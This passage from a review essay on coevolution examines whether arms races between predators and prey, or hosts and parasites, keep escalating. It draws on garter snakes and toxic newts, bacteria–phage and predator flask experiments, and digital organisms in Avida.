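| Upper Yuba River | 0.23 | 0.08–0.57 | 0.32 |
| South Fork American River | 0.27 | 0.09–0.44 | 1.14 |
| Upper Kings River | 0.72 | 0.10–1.63 | 2.19 |
| Upper Tule River | 1.25 | 0.02–5.48 | 1.85 |

Newt toxicity and snake resistance are both low and closely matched in the north. In the south both are higher, and the snakes have the advantage. Reimche and colleagues classify five southern watersheds as mismatched, but their listed distances do not follow from their formula, which would put only two past their cut-off. By a more direct comparison, the average newt in three of the watersheds has too little toxin to slow the average snake even to 85 per cent of its normal speed.

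Reciprocal selection could continue at the Upper Tule River, even though the average snake there is ahead. Reimche and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs of one newt and one snake for each pairing of species they simulated. In the Upper Tule River simulation, some newts were too toxic for the snake they met, some snakes were unaffected, and other pairs fell in between. This would not be a mismatch by the stricter standard of Hanifin and colleagues, which takes the full range of newts into account.

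Evidence from the second snake species makes it less likely that the pattern in the common garter snake is a coincidence. But the two species share some of the same newts and part of the same region, so the same local conditions could have produced both patterns. For example, Sierra garter snakes in the south might depend more on newts for food.

Reimche and colleagues also note that newts living where there are no garter snakes have very little toxin, often too little to detect. We would expect this if snakes select for toxicity, though such places may differ in other ways.

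### What resistance costs

If resistance has disadvantages, snakes that have escaped the race should gradually lose some of the resistance they no longer need, though they could not safely return to the ancestral channel while the newts remained toxic. If the newts then also lost toxin, the race could eventually start again. If resistance has no disadvantages, the snakes could stay ahead indefinitely.

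There is strong evidence that resistance to the newts' toxin impairs the snakes' sodium channels and muscles. Del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, studied common garter snakes and a related species, *Thamnophis atratus*, which evolved resistance through a different set of changes to the channel. When they put each species' changes into a rat's sodium channel, each open channel conducted 54 per cent less with those of the common garter snake and 29 per cent less with those of *T. atratus*. Muscles from resistant common garter snakes twitched with about a fifth of the force of muscles from sensitive ones, and in *T. atratus* the figure was about a third.

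The studies give different accounts of how the channel changes cause this weakness. In their 2018 experiments, Hague and colleagues found that the snake channel with four changes needed a stronger electrical stimulus to open. When del Carlo and colleagues tested the same four changes in a rat channel, they found no such difference, perhaps because the channels came from different species.

In whole animals, the results conflict. Hague and colleagues compared the crawling speeds of newborn snakes with different versions of the channel. In California, snakes with two copies of the most resistant version were slower than snakes with the ancestral one. In the Pacific Northwest, where the snakes' channels are less resistant, the researchers found no such relationship. This suggests that resistance slows snakes only when it is high, and this slowing could help to stop escalation.

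In *Phenotypic consequences of adaptive toxin production and resistance in coevolutionary partners*, a dissertation at the University of Nevada, Reno, Moniz (2022) found little evidence that resistance reduced sprint speed or endurance in three species of garter snake. Resistance did not affect resting metabolism in the two species tested, even at an unfavourable temperature. Some resistant snakes did differ in how long they spent fleeing and defending themselves. Moniz suggests that the snakes may somehow compensate for their weaker muscles.

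A much weaker muscle therefore does not always make a snake noticeably slower. Even if resistant snakes were slower, resistance would be a disadvantage only if they left fewer offspring when there were no toxic newts to eat. This is plausible, because crawling speed affects survival in some populations of garter snakes, but none of these experiments measured how resistance affects survival or reproduction.

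Moniz also says the mosaic includes populations whose newts could incapacitate any garter snake and escape. But Hanifin and colleagues found no such population in the 28 places they studied, and neither did the two surveys from 2020. Reimche and colleagues found individual newts that could defeat some of the local snakes, but that is a much weaker result.

### Different places are not different times

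Hanifin and colleagues arrange their sites into a sequence in which newts begin with little toxin, both species escalate, and in some places the snakes escape the arms race. But they measured each site at roughly one point in its history, so they had to infer the sequence by assuming that the populations are at different stages of a similar process.

The populations might instead have stopped escalating at different levels. Suppose newts in three valleys average 0.1, 1 and 4 milligrams of toxin, and the snakes in each valley have resistance to match. The valleys could be at early, middle and late stages of the same arms race. Or all three could have been at equilibrium for thousands of years, because toxin takes fewer resources to make in the third valley or newts are a more important food for snakes there. The valleys could also be at different points in a cycle. A single survey would give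 the same numbers in each case.

Migration makes the comparison even harder, because a population's traits may partly reflect selection elsewhere. If highly resistant snakes moved into a valley where the newts had never been very toxic, it would look as if an arms race had ended there.

Hanifin and colleagues offer a way to test whether the sites are stages of one process. If they are, and if selection and genetics are similar everywhere, toxin and resistance should be highest where snakes and newts have lived together longest. Measuring the same sites again decades later would be a more direct test. It could show whether newts are becoming more toxic at a place like Benton in Oregon, where toxin levels are very high and the arms race may still be under way. But these animals are long-lived, so even several decades would cover few generations, and a slow arms race could look as if it had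 stopped.

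## Laboratory evolution: microbes whose races slow down or change character

Bacteria can go through several hundred generations in under two years, so researchers can watch both species evolve from a known starting point. They usually grow the two together in a flask and move a small sample to fresh food every few days. If the sample is 1 per cent of the total, the organisms have to multiply a hundredfold to recover, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Researchers also freeze samples along the way for time-shift tests.

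### Predators in flasks

The bacterium *Bdellovibrio bacteriovorus* enters other bacteria, feeds on their contents and bursts them to release its offspring. In *Ecological Conditions Affect Evolutionary Trajectory in a Predator-Prey System*, Gallet, Tully and Evans (2009) describe a long experiment with this predator and *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a prey species that grows in three forms. The outcome depended on how they disturbed the populations. Under some conditions, one form of the prey evolved moderate resistance and kept coevolving with the predators. Under others, a different form evolved extreme resistance, and the predators did not adapt to it.

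Moderate resistance had drawbacks for the prey. But Gallet and colleagues found no sign that extreme resistance slowed the prey's growth or reduced the numbers they could reach, so increasing drawbacks probably did not end this race. It looks more like the prey got too far ahead for the predators to respond, as garter snakes did with newts.

*Bacterial predator-prey coevolution accelerates genome evolution and selects on virulence-associated prey defences* (Nair, Vasse and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence that both sides adapted. The predator, *Myxococcus xanthus*, breaks other bacteria open from the outside. The researchers grew it with *Escherichia coli* in 12 flasks for 25 rounds of three and a half days each, or about 166 generations. The prey lived on glucose, which the predators can't use, so the predators had to eat the prey. Predators that received glucose but no prey died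 out within five rounds.

At the end of the experiment, Nair and colleagues made prey from these flasks compete with prey that had evolved without predators. The coevolved prey did better when predators were present, whether or not those predators had evolved during it, but had no advantage without predators. The coevolved predators outcompeted their ancestors on every food, and by the widest margin on coevolved prey. This suggests that the prey adapted to the predators and the predators then adapted to the changed prey.

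Much of the prey's adaptation involved loss of function. In 11 of the 12 flasks, some prey had mutations in the gene for OmpT, an enzyme in the cell's outer membrane, and many of these mutations disabled it. When Nair and colleagues deleted the gene from ancestral prey, the prey did better, but only when predators were present. A bacterium without OmpT has one part fewer than its ancestor, so by that measure this defence made the prey simpler. By round 18, ten of the flasks also contained prey cells coated in slime that the predators had trouble penetrating, but these cells made up at most about a fifth of the prey.

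Prey that lived with predators accumulated about 2.7 times as many mutations as prey that lived alone, even excluding lineages with raised mutation rates. This shows that they evolved faster, but not in which direction. Of the 36 predator cells that Nair and colleagues sequenced, 34 had a mutation in the same gene, which suggests that new versions of the gene had largely replaced the old one. In most flasks, however, prey with and without OmpT mutations lived side by side. The mutations might still have been spreading, or selection might have been fluctuating. Nair and colleagues point out that tests of the final populations alone cannot distinguish an arms race from fluctuating selection.

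Predators can also change a lot without clearly becoming better at living on their original prey. Cairns, Moerman and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution in interacting species alters predator life-history traits, behaviour and morphology*, studied *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled predator that swims after bacteria. They grew it separately with each of seven prey species for 89 weeks, or about 600 generations. They then combined ancestral and evolved predators with ancestral and evolved prey and measured how fast the predators multiplied.

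Predators usually multiplied more slowly on evolved prey. Ancestral predators multiplied on evolved *Sphingomonas* at 38 per cent of their rate on ancestral *Sphingomonas*, compared with 79 per cent for *E. coli* and 109 per cent for *Serratia*. The evolved predators swam in straighter lines than their ancestors. They were also up to 1.3 times as large when prey were scarce, and up to 1.25 times as fast when predators were crowded. These changes should help them find food. After a simple arms race, evolved predators should also grow faster than their ancestors on ancestral prey, but these did not grow detectably faster.

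Cairns and colleagues suggest several explanations. Selection may have been weaker on the predators, in line with the life-dinner principle. Useful mutations would also have been rarer among the predators, because each millilitre held about 10,000 of them and 100 million bacteria. Or the prey may have evolved to form clumps. Fast, straight swimming helps a predator find scattered clumps but makes little difference when single prey cells are everywhere. In that case the predators did adapt, but to a new kind of prey. The growth rates fit this last explanation to some extent, as switching from ancestral to evolved *Sphingomonas* reduced the growth rate of evolved predators by 54 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for ancestral predators.

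### Why viruses are informative

Many of the most detailed experiments use phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage is a parasite because it needs only one host to develop in, whereas a predator eats many prey. But the phages in these experiments must burst their host cell to spread, so a successful attack kills the victim, as it does in predation. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, consider such phages useful for comparison with other antagonistic interactions.

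Phages are an imperfect stand-in for predators. They usually have larger populations and shorter generations than their hosts, while most predators are rarer and slower to reproduce than their prey. A phage that never infects a cell also leaves no offspring, whereas a predator that misses one meal can still reproduce. Both differences should make phages adapt faster than most predators, so it is more significant when phages fail to keep up with their hosts.

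### Races that end for lack of a mutation

In early experiments with *E. coli* and various phages, coevolution lasted only between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, according to Koskella and Brockhurst. In a full cycle, bacteria evolve resistance and phages then overcome it. Coevolution always stopped when bacteria evolved a kind of resistance that the phages could not overcome.

In 1985 Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin proposed that bacteria have an advantage over phages in the mutations available to them. A phage has to attach to a particular molecule on the bacterium's surface, and many different mutations let the bacterium escape by changing or losing that molecule. Far fewer mutations then let the phage attach to the altered molecule or to a different one.

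This can stop a race. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 bacterium in 10 million loses the molecule by mutation. A population of a billion will contain about a hundred resistant cells before the phages arrive. If only 1 phage in a trillion has a mutation that overcomes the resistance, a population of 10 billion phages has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. The phages would probably fail even if better attack had no disadvantages.

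The early experiments may exaggerate the problem. Koskella and Brockhurst point out that the *E. coli* strain had long been kept in laboratories and had known defects in the surface molecules that many phages use. The phages had also specialised on that strain. In a more recent experiment, an extensive arms race began only after phage λ evolved the ability to attach to a different surface molecule. A race that has stopped for lack of a mutation can therefore start again when the mutation appears.

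With some defences, the phage has an easier task than the bacteria. In the CRISPR system, bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA and cut up any invading DNA that matches. A phage can escape through a mutation in the matching stretch. Koskella and Brockhurst describe an experiment in which, after a week, all the bacteria in a population of *Streptococcus thermophilus* had stored at least one piece of phage DNA. If complexity means the number of stored facts about the environment, these bacteria had become more complex. But over 15 days, a common piece rose and fell in frequency, so the population did not simply accumulate facts.

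### A race that slows down

In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported a much longer race between *P. fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2. To test for resistance, a researcher puts a line of phages on a plate and streaks bacteria across it. Bacteria that keep growing where they meet the line are resistant. The bacteria evolved resistance to more and more types of phage, and the phages evolved to infect more and more types of bacteria. Long experiments with this pair have lasted about 450 bacterial generations.

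The escalation stops partway through such experiments. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall, Scanlan and colleagues, 2011) combined tests of which phages could infect which bacteria with data on the gene for the phage's tail fibre, which is involved in infection. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, new types of bacteria and phages repeatedly replaced the old. Then the number of phage types that bacteria could resist levelled off, as did the number of bacterial types that phages could infect. Evolution continued, with different types becoming common in turn.

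Hall and colleagues attribute the change to growing losses of fitness. Bacteria resist the phage by altering surface molecules that have other functions, and these alterations reduce the bacteria's fitness. Poullain, Gandon and colleagues tested individual phages in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions* (2008) and found that phages able to infect many types of bacteria also have reduced fitness.

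Suppose there are ten types of phage and a bacterium can resist only three at once. Phages that can infect the most common bacteria multiply fastest, so the most common combination of resistances becomes a disadvantage. Bacteria with a rarer combination then become common, and phages that can infect them spread. A bacterium from generation 400 may resist as many types of phage as one from generation 300, but not the same types. The model by Ispolatov and colleagues allowed such swapping.

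Prey that face a true predator can also have to give up more growth for the same defence as the predator improves. Huang, Traulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamical trade-offs arise from antagonistic coevolution and decrease intraspecific diversity*, studied *P. fluorescens* that had evolved with *Tetrahymena* for about 1,000 bacterial generations and 550 predator generations. The evolved bacteria grew more slowly than their ancestors. A small loss of growth came with a large improvement in defence against predators that had never lived with bacteria, but a similar loss came with almost no improvement against coevolved predators. The evidence is limited because each curve relating growth to defence rests on only four bacterial populations.

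In *Outer membrane changes enable evolutionary escape from bacterial predation*, Mridha, Mattmann and colleagues (2026) measured how defence affects prey growth when the predators can't evolve. They exposed *E. coli* to *Bdellovibrio* for 15 rounds, filtering out the predators after each one. Eight lineages faced about ten predators per prey cell, eight faced about 2.5, and eight faced none. Resistance was widespread after only two rounds, and evolved more strongly where there were more predators. The more resistant lineages tended to grow more slowly without predators. They often had less OmpF, a protein that forms channels in the outer membrane, so this defence too came largely from reducing something the cell already had.

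Resistance to the same predator therefore involved a clear trade-off in *E. coli* but no detectable one in the most resistant *P. fluorescens*. Other defences also involve trade-offs. *Bacillus subtilis in defense mode* (van Gestel, Koo and colleagues, 2025) found that *B. subtilis* can avoid being eaten by an amoeba by forming long filaments or clumps, but then grows more slowly. Such trade-offs seem to be common, but they do not reliably stop a race.

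The length of an experiment affects which outcome researchers see. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review, notes that short experiments often show arms races, but the longer work on *P. fluorescens* showed a shift to fluctuating selection. If Hall and colleagues had stopped after 200 generations, they would have seen mainly escalation. The 166 generations in the *Myxococcus* experiment might likewise cover only the beginning of a longer process.

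### Rare encounters in soil

The same bacterium and phage behave differently in soil. Gómez and Buckling (2011), in *Bacteria–phage antagonistic coevolution in soil*, put marked *P. fluorescens* and their phages into soil with other microbes, and later recovered samples. The bacteria were more resistant to phages of their own time than to phages from the past or the future, a sign of fluctuating selection rather than an arms race. Yet coevolution was about as fast as in test tubes, according to Waters, in *Evolution outside the lab*. The bacteria were losing old resistance as they gained new. Gómez and Buckling thought that high resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness too much in soil.

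Another possible reason is that bacteria in soil meet phages less often. Suppose that resistance to one more type of phage reduces a bacterium's growth by 5 per cent. Resistance is a net benefit if that type would otherwise kill 20 per cent of the bacteria in each generation, but not if encounters are so rare that it would kill only 2 per cent.

Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, tested this idea over 14 days. They left some soil undisturbed, stirred some once a day and shook some continuously in water, with six populations of bacteria and phages for each treatment. In the undisturbed and stirred soil, bacteria were again most resistant to phages from their own time. In the shaken mixture, resistance and infectivity both kept rising, as in an arms race.

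Shaking also releases nutrients, so Gómez and colleagues added nutrients to soil in a second experiment. The bacteria became more numerous and more resistant on average, but selection still fluctuated. The nutrients also reduced the number of phages, whereas mixing had increased it, so encounters probably rose less than with mixing. In a computer model, mixing likewise moved the bacteria towards an arms race when each encounter had a low chance of infection. When that chance was higher, an arms race occurred with or without mixing.

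This is good evidence that encounter rates matter, but weaker evidence for a lasting arms race. Gómez and colleagues compared populations from only three days (0, 9 and 14), too few to rule out a cycle. The race in the shaken mixture might also have slowed later, as it does in test tubes.

Food does seem to matter outside soil. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that a richer medium moved the same pair towards an arms race. Extra nutrients can reduce the fitness that bacteria lose by being resistant, and can increase the number of bacteria that phages meet. A changing food supply can hold escalation back. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* describes an experiment that alternated populations between rich and poor media. If the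 medium changes quickly, a mutation may lose its advantage before it spreads through the population.

But more encounters do not always prolong a race. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, found that mixing and a poor food supply each made the phages more likely to die out. Mixing selects for stronger resistance in the bacteria, and if the phages cannot overcome it, they die out and the race ends.

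### When other species are present

Most of these experiments follow one pair of species, but in nature each species would have many neighbours. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community*, Castledine, Padfield and colleagues (2025) studied three soil bacteria, each with a phage that attacks only that species. They grew each pair separately and all three pairs together for eight weeks, or about 53 generations if the bacteria only replaced what each weekly dilution removed. After two weeks, they tested samples of the bacteria against the ancestral phages.

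| Bacterium | Resistant when grown alone with its phage | Resistant in the community | What happened to its phage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ochrobactrum* | 54% | 0% | Survived for eight weeks |
| *Pseudomonas* | 7% | 0% | Died out within about four weeks |
| *Variovorax* | 100% | 90% | Died out within about four weeks |

Castledine and colleagues conclude that the community inhibited resistance in all three species, but only the difference for *Ochrobactrum* was statistically significant. Competition had reduced *Ochrobactrum*'s numbers to little more than a third, and its phage was on average about 15 times rarer in the community. Fewer encounters with phage would weaken selection for resistance, and a smaller population would produce fewer resistant mutants.

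The *Variovorax* phage seems to have ended up like the phages in the early *E. coli* experiments, since nearly all its hosts became resistant. Resistance is a less obvious explanation for the loss of the *Pseudomonas* phage, because few of its hosts were resistant after two weeks. By then, this phage survived in only one of the six cultures without other bacteria, but in five of the six communities. Other species can thus slow the evolution of resistance in one bacterium and help the phage of another persist a little longer.

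*Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community* (2025), by contrast, reports that additional species did not weaken coevolution between *Pseudomonas* and *Variovorax* over ten weeks. The experiment tested each bacterium against past, present and future populations of the other. But the two are competitors that neither eat nor infect each other, so the result may not apply to predators and prey.

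Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew *P. fluorescens* with one or two genetic types of its phage. The bacteria quickly evolved resistance and the phages responded, but adding the second type limited the arms race.

### What flasks leave out

Some of the evolution in laboratory predator-prey experiments is adaptation to the flask rather than to the predator. *Genomic and phenotypic diversification of Pseudomonas aeruginosa during sustained exposure* (2026) compares six lines of the bacterium that evolved with the predator *Tetrahymena* and six that evolved without it. The predator increased genetic diversity, but the main targets of adaptation were largely the same in both groups. Without the predator-free lines, a researcher could easily mistake these shared adaptations for defences.

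The transfers also affect the result. *The effect of dilution rate and transfer interval* notes that the size of the transferred sample determines how many predators and prey die, and the time between transfers determines how long they interact, yet researchers often pay little attention to either. Discarding 99 per cent of a population is as likely to remove a well-defended cell as a poorly defended one. In the model by McLean and colleagues, selection on a defence is proportional to the share of deaths that predators cause, so these random deaths should weaken that selection.

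Flask experiments usually exclude migrants too. Koskella and Brockhurst report that low or intermediate rates of migration, below about 1 per cent per generation, can speed up coevolution by bringing in useful genetic variants. A closed population may therefore run out of suitable mutations when a wild one would not. Even the soil experiments were much simpler than nature. Buckling told Waters that wild bacteria also face predatory protists, other phages and many more species of bacteria.

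Researchers also often begin with a pair that has not been evolving together. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that extensive arms races may be common in such new relationships, or when a phage starts to target a new surface molecule. Laboratory experiments may therefore show more escalation than occurs between wild species that have lived together for thousands of generations.

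## Digital organisms: prey that improve without becoming more complex

Microbes evolve fast enough for researchers to watch, but it is hard to judge how complex a bacterium's behaviour is. If the organisms are computer programs, researchers can record everything an organism does and whether each action depended on something it had sensed. They can also run the same history dozens of times, or replace one species with an earlier version of itself.

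### Programs that copy themselves

Much of this work uses Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Each organism in Avida is a short program whose genome is the list of instructions it runs (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). Some of these instructions copy the list into a new region of memory, which becomes the offspring. Occasional copying errors give offspring mutations. Most are harmful or do nothing, but a few help a program leave more copies.

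In Avida, programs compete for space and processor time, so those that leave more copies displace the others. Nobody has to score the programs, whereas researchers who evolve robots usually write a formula to score them. However, experimenters can award extra processor time to programs that complete logic tasks, as *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) notes. They also decide how much food there is and what a predator gains from a kill.

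Selection for copying does not by itself favour complexity. In Tierra, an earlier system by Thomas Ray, genomes became shorter because a short program takes less time to copy. Some organisms ran their neighbours' copying code and so needed fewer instructions of their own.

### Predators enter the grid

Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, used Avida to ask whether predators make prey more complex. Their organisms lived on a 251-by-251-cell grid where food grew back after it was eaten. Prey had to eat ten units of food before they could reproduce. Each run began with nine identical prey that moved at random and tried to eat wherever they were. Organisms could see up to ten cells ahead, but only if they evolved instructions for using their sensors, and seeing helped only if they also evolved a response to what they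 saw.

The runs began without predators. In some runs, a mutation could give an organism an attack instruction, and any organism that made a kill became a predator. A predator received only a tenth of the food its victim had eaten, so it had to catch several prey to reproduce.

Each treatment had 30 runs of two million time steps, or about 19,500 prey generations. Predators took about two and a half times as long to reproduce, so they had roughly 7,800 generations.

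Wagner and colleagues measured complexity as the share of an organism's actions that used information from its sensors. An organism that executes 3,000 instructions, 150 of which depend on sensor information, scores 0.05. At the end of the runs, prey that had evolved with predators averaged 0.094, compared with 0.050 for prey that had evolved alone. Making the landscape more complicated by adding walls to the grid had no detectable effect. The predators' score rose steadily throughout the runs.

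By this measure, both species became more complex, so the experiment is not a case of coevolution without escalation. More unusually, prey also improved during periods when their complexity barely changed.

### Better at escaping, but no more complex

Wagner and colleagues measured improvement with time-shift tests, in which they put predators from the middle of each run with prey from every stage of the same run. The predators made 0.937 successful attacks per 1,000 instructions against the earliest prey and 0.636 against the latest, about a third fewer. The rate fell steadily from earlier to later prey, even across the second quarter of the runs, when the prey's use of sensed information hardly rose.

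The predators improved too. Later predators caught more prey from the middle of the run than earlier predators did. These steady trends suggest lasting progress on both sides rather than a cycle. But each test used opponents from only one point in the run, so it is unclear whether the latest prey would also have done best against the first predators.

The experiments gave no clear evidence that prey improved by running further and further from predators. If they had, removing the predators should have reduced the prey's movement by more at the end of a run than at the beginning. The reduction was about 15 per cent early on and 21 per cent at the end, but the uncertainty in each figure was much larger than the difference between them. Both species also ended up moving less than at their peak.

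Wagner and colleagues proposed that the prey were in a strategy chase, switching among equally complex behaviours as predators adapted. For example, a hunted animal could zigzag, hide, or stop and turn. These responses might all use the same amount of information, but a predator that has adapted to one may do badly against another. They also compared two grey moths, one that prefers to rest on grey trees and one that prefers black trees. The first is probably safer, but its behaviour is no more complex.

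To see how much the prey explored, Wagner and colleagues plotted the average number of moves prey made in each population against the average number of turns. Of the 30 prey populations with predators, 27 shifted to a region of frequent movement that no population without predators reached, and stayed there. Prey populations with predators also travelled further across the plot, with a median total distance of 11,222 units, against 6,399 for prey alone. The predators' own median was much higher, at 74,243.

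This is weaker evidence for a chase than it may seem. Most of the prey ended up in the same region, which looks more like one large shift in a common direction than wandering. The distances are also hard to compare, because a more active population can cover a greater distance even if its strategy never changes. If the average number of moves fluctuates by 1 per cent between records, a population that averages 400 moves shifts by four moves each time, while one that averages 50 shifts by half a move.

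Counts of moves and turns could also miss real exploration. A prey organism that flees when it sees a predator might move as often as one that wanders at random, despite having a completely different strategy. The best evidence for the chase is therefore indirect. Prey kept getting harder to catch, but neither their movement nor their use of information rose enough to explain it.

### Skills that also helped to find food

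Prey that had evolved with predators were also better at finding food. Wagner and colleagues pitted every prey population that had evolved with predators against every one that had evolved alone, in a world without predators. The typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests, compared with 7 for the typical population that had evolved alone. The advantage was greater when food grew back at a quarter of the usual rate.

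The prey from the predator-free world lost to the prey from the predator runs, even though they had spent 19,500 generations adapting to that world. To find out why, Wagner and colleagues altered the prey's sensors so that they never detected food. This reduced the fitness of fully evolved prey from the predator runs by almost 10 per cent, but hardly affected prey that had evolved alone, because they had evolved to eat largely without using their sensors to find food.

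Wagner and colleagues suggest that evolution reused parts of the prey's escape behaviour. An organism that turns away when it sees a predator already has most of what it needs to turn towards food. In another test, prey that had evolved with food to find were also better at avoiding predators than prey that gained food just by moving. But Wagner and colleagues advise caution about this result because the test changed the environment so much.

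Another possible reason is that prey without predators had little need to look for food. The experimenters limited these populations to 700 organisms. If each organism ate ten units of food and reproduced after 100 time steps, the earliest the rules allowed, the population would eat about 70 units per step, while the grid could grow back up to 630. Prey that lived with predators had no such limit on their numbers, so they may have competed harder for food. Some of their advantage might therefore have come from crowding rather than from skills that first evolved for escaping predators.

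### How far the result goes

The experiment also set a floor of 700 prey. Whenever the population was below that, every attack failed, and the target lost a tenth of its stored food instead of its life. This kept the numbers of prey comparable between runs and prevented predators from wiping them out, which removed one of the ways an arms race can end. It also made failing to escape less harmful when prey were scarce.

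The floor also makes the attack rates harder to interpret. If it applied in the time-shift tests too, the number of successful attacks depended partly on how quickly prey replaced those that had died. Prey that bred faster would allow more kills, even if they were no worse at escaping.

Complexity is measured narrowly here, as the share of an organism's actions that use sensed information. The prey became "no more complex" only in the sense that this share did not rise much. The share stays the same if an organism doubles both the actions that use sensed information and those that don't. An organism that repeats one simple reflex all its life can score higher than one with ten different rules that it seldom uses. The prey may therefore have gained new rules during the second quarter of the runs without any change in their score.

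Wagner and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not examine how far the process was reciprocal. Comparing prey with and without predators shows how predators affect prey evolution, but not whether the predators had to keep evolving. A varied population of predators that never changed might have had the same effect.

These questions remain open. An externally reviewed version appeared in *Evolution in Action* (2020), which Banzhaf, Cheng and colleagues edited, but it reports the same runs and results, and no independent repeat of the experiment seems to exist. *From Cues to Signals* used Avida's predators to study how prey evolve warning signals and mimicry instead. Most work on coevolution in Avida has used parasites, and one of these studies tested whether the parasites had to keep evolving.

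### Parasites with a memory

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), digital hosts could obtain resources by performing any of nine logic functions. Only NAND, which returns "false" when both inputs are true and "true" otherwise, was built into the programming language. Organisms could construct the others by combining NAND operations, and a function's complexity was the smallest number of these operations needed to perform it. NOT and NAND each take one, and the most complex function, EQU, which checks whether two inputs are equal, takes five.

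A parasite could infect a host if the two performed at least one function in common, and the parasite then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. All nine functions earned a host the same resources, so the only possible benefit of a more complex function was escape from parasites. The hosts started with the function NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 runs with parasites and in none of the 50 runs without them.

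This differs from an arms race because a complex function does not beat a simple one. A host that performs EQU has no protection against a parasite that also performs EQU, while a host that performs NOT is safe from parasites that don't. Because the interaction depends on matching functions, hosts and parasites could have alternated between two simple ones indefinitely.

Zaman and colleagues attribute the rise to what they call memory. If parasites infect hosts through NOT, the hosts can escape by switching to NAND. If the parasites then switch to NAND and lose NOT, the hosts can safely return to NOT. But if the parasites gain NAND and keep NOT, neither of the two simplest functions is safe, and the next escape requires a more complex one. The parasites did evolve this way, often performing four or five functions each, while most hosts performed just one.

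To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues removed the variety that the memory depends on. They picked a single host that resisted the current parasite, then a single parasite that could infect that host, and repeated the process. After 50 rounds, the hosts had become no more complex than hosts that had never met a parasite.

Two further experiments prevented the parasites from evolving in response to the hosts. In one, hosts faced a fixed, varied mixture of parasites taken from halfway through an earlier run. In the other, the mixture changed as it had in the earlier run, regardless of what the current hosts did. In both experiments, hosts became more complex than those that evolved without parasites, but much less complex than those in full coevolution.

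The unchanging mixture is the cleaner comparison because hosts drove the parasites extinct in only three of 49 runs. When the parasites followed their old history, hosts drove them extinct in 30 runs and then evolved without any parasites, which may account for part of the difference. A diverse set of enemies can therefore raise complexity without evolving, but enemies that evolve in response raise it further.

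Even then, complexity did not keep rising. Zaman and colleagues also started runs with hosts and parasites that performed EQU. The hosts first became simpler, because switching to simple functions let them easily escape parasites that performed only EQU. As parasites acquired those functions too, host complexity levelled off at about the same value as in the runs that started with NOT. Coevolution seems to hold complexity near an equilibrium that is higher than the one without parasites, and populations can approach it from above or below.

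The list of nine functions also put a ceiling on complexity. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) describes Foodchain, a model without such a ceiling. Its organisms attack and defend with strings of letters, and an attack succeeds if the prey has no matching defence. A long enough attack string always gets past a given defence, so there is always a more complex attack that works, and complexity can grow without limit.

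### When parasites forget or die out

In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues repeated the main comparison in a different system, Symbulation. Hosts evolved EQU in 16 of 50 runs with parasites, very close to the original result, but no hosts got beyond NOT without them.

Kelley and colleagues then gave hosts more resources for performing more complex functions. Hosts now evolved functions of at least the second-highest complexity in every run, with or without parasites. The parasites died out in 36 of 50 runs, because a host that escaped them by evolving a more complex function also earned more resources, and its descendants took over before the parasites could adapt. Parasites were therefore important for complexity only when it had no other benefit.

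Each organism in this system could perform only one type of function, so no single parasite could hold a memory of several. The parasite population could still hold such a memory if different members performed different functions. But Kelley and colleagues recorded the most complex function that a host population performed at any time during a run, so their figures do not show whether the hosts kept that function.

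In *Saved by the Symbiont*, Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues followed hosts over time in the same system, again with one function per organism. Infected hosts were likely to die during periodic episodes of stress. When these episodes were frequent, parasites led hosts to evolve complex functions, although all functions brought the same benefit. In several runs, however, the hosts switched back and forth between complex and simple functions. After the hosts escaped by performing a complex function, the parasites returned to simple ones. In one run, the hosts then repeatedly lost the complex function, died in greater numbers and regained it.

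Memory might also be less effective in nature than in the 2014 experiment. Poullain and colleagues found that phages that can infect many types of bacteria have reduced fitness. If keeping old abilities reduces parasites' fitness too much, the parasites will lose them, and hosts can safely return to a function they had abandoned.

### A cycle in what predators see

*Exploring the coevolution of predator and prey morphology and behavior* (Olson, Hintze and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar back-and-forth in simulated predators. The model includes the predator confusion effect, in which a predator has more trouble catching an animal when it sees many others nearby. An attack succeeds with probability 1/n, where n is the number of prey the predator can see close to its target, including the target.

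Suppose the target has five neighbours. A predator with a wide view sees all six animals and succeeds one time in six. A predator with a narrow view that takes in only the target and one neighbour succeeds half the time. Swarming prey should therefore select for predators with a narrower view.

Olson and colleagues let the predators' angle of view evolve along with the behaviour of both species for 25,000 generations. In the run that they show in detail, the following sequence occurred repeatedly:

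1. Prey evolve to swarm, which confuses predators with a wide view.
2. Predators evolve a narrower view, often less than 100 degrees.
3. Swarming no longer protects the prey, and they evolve to scatter.
4. Predators with a wider view find scattered prey sooner, so the view widens and swarming becomes useful again.

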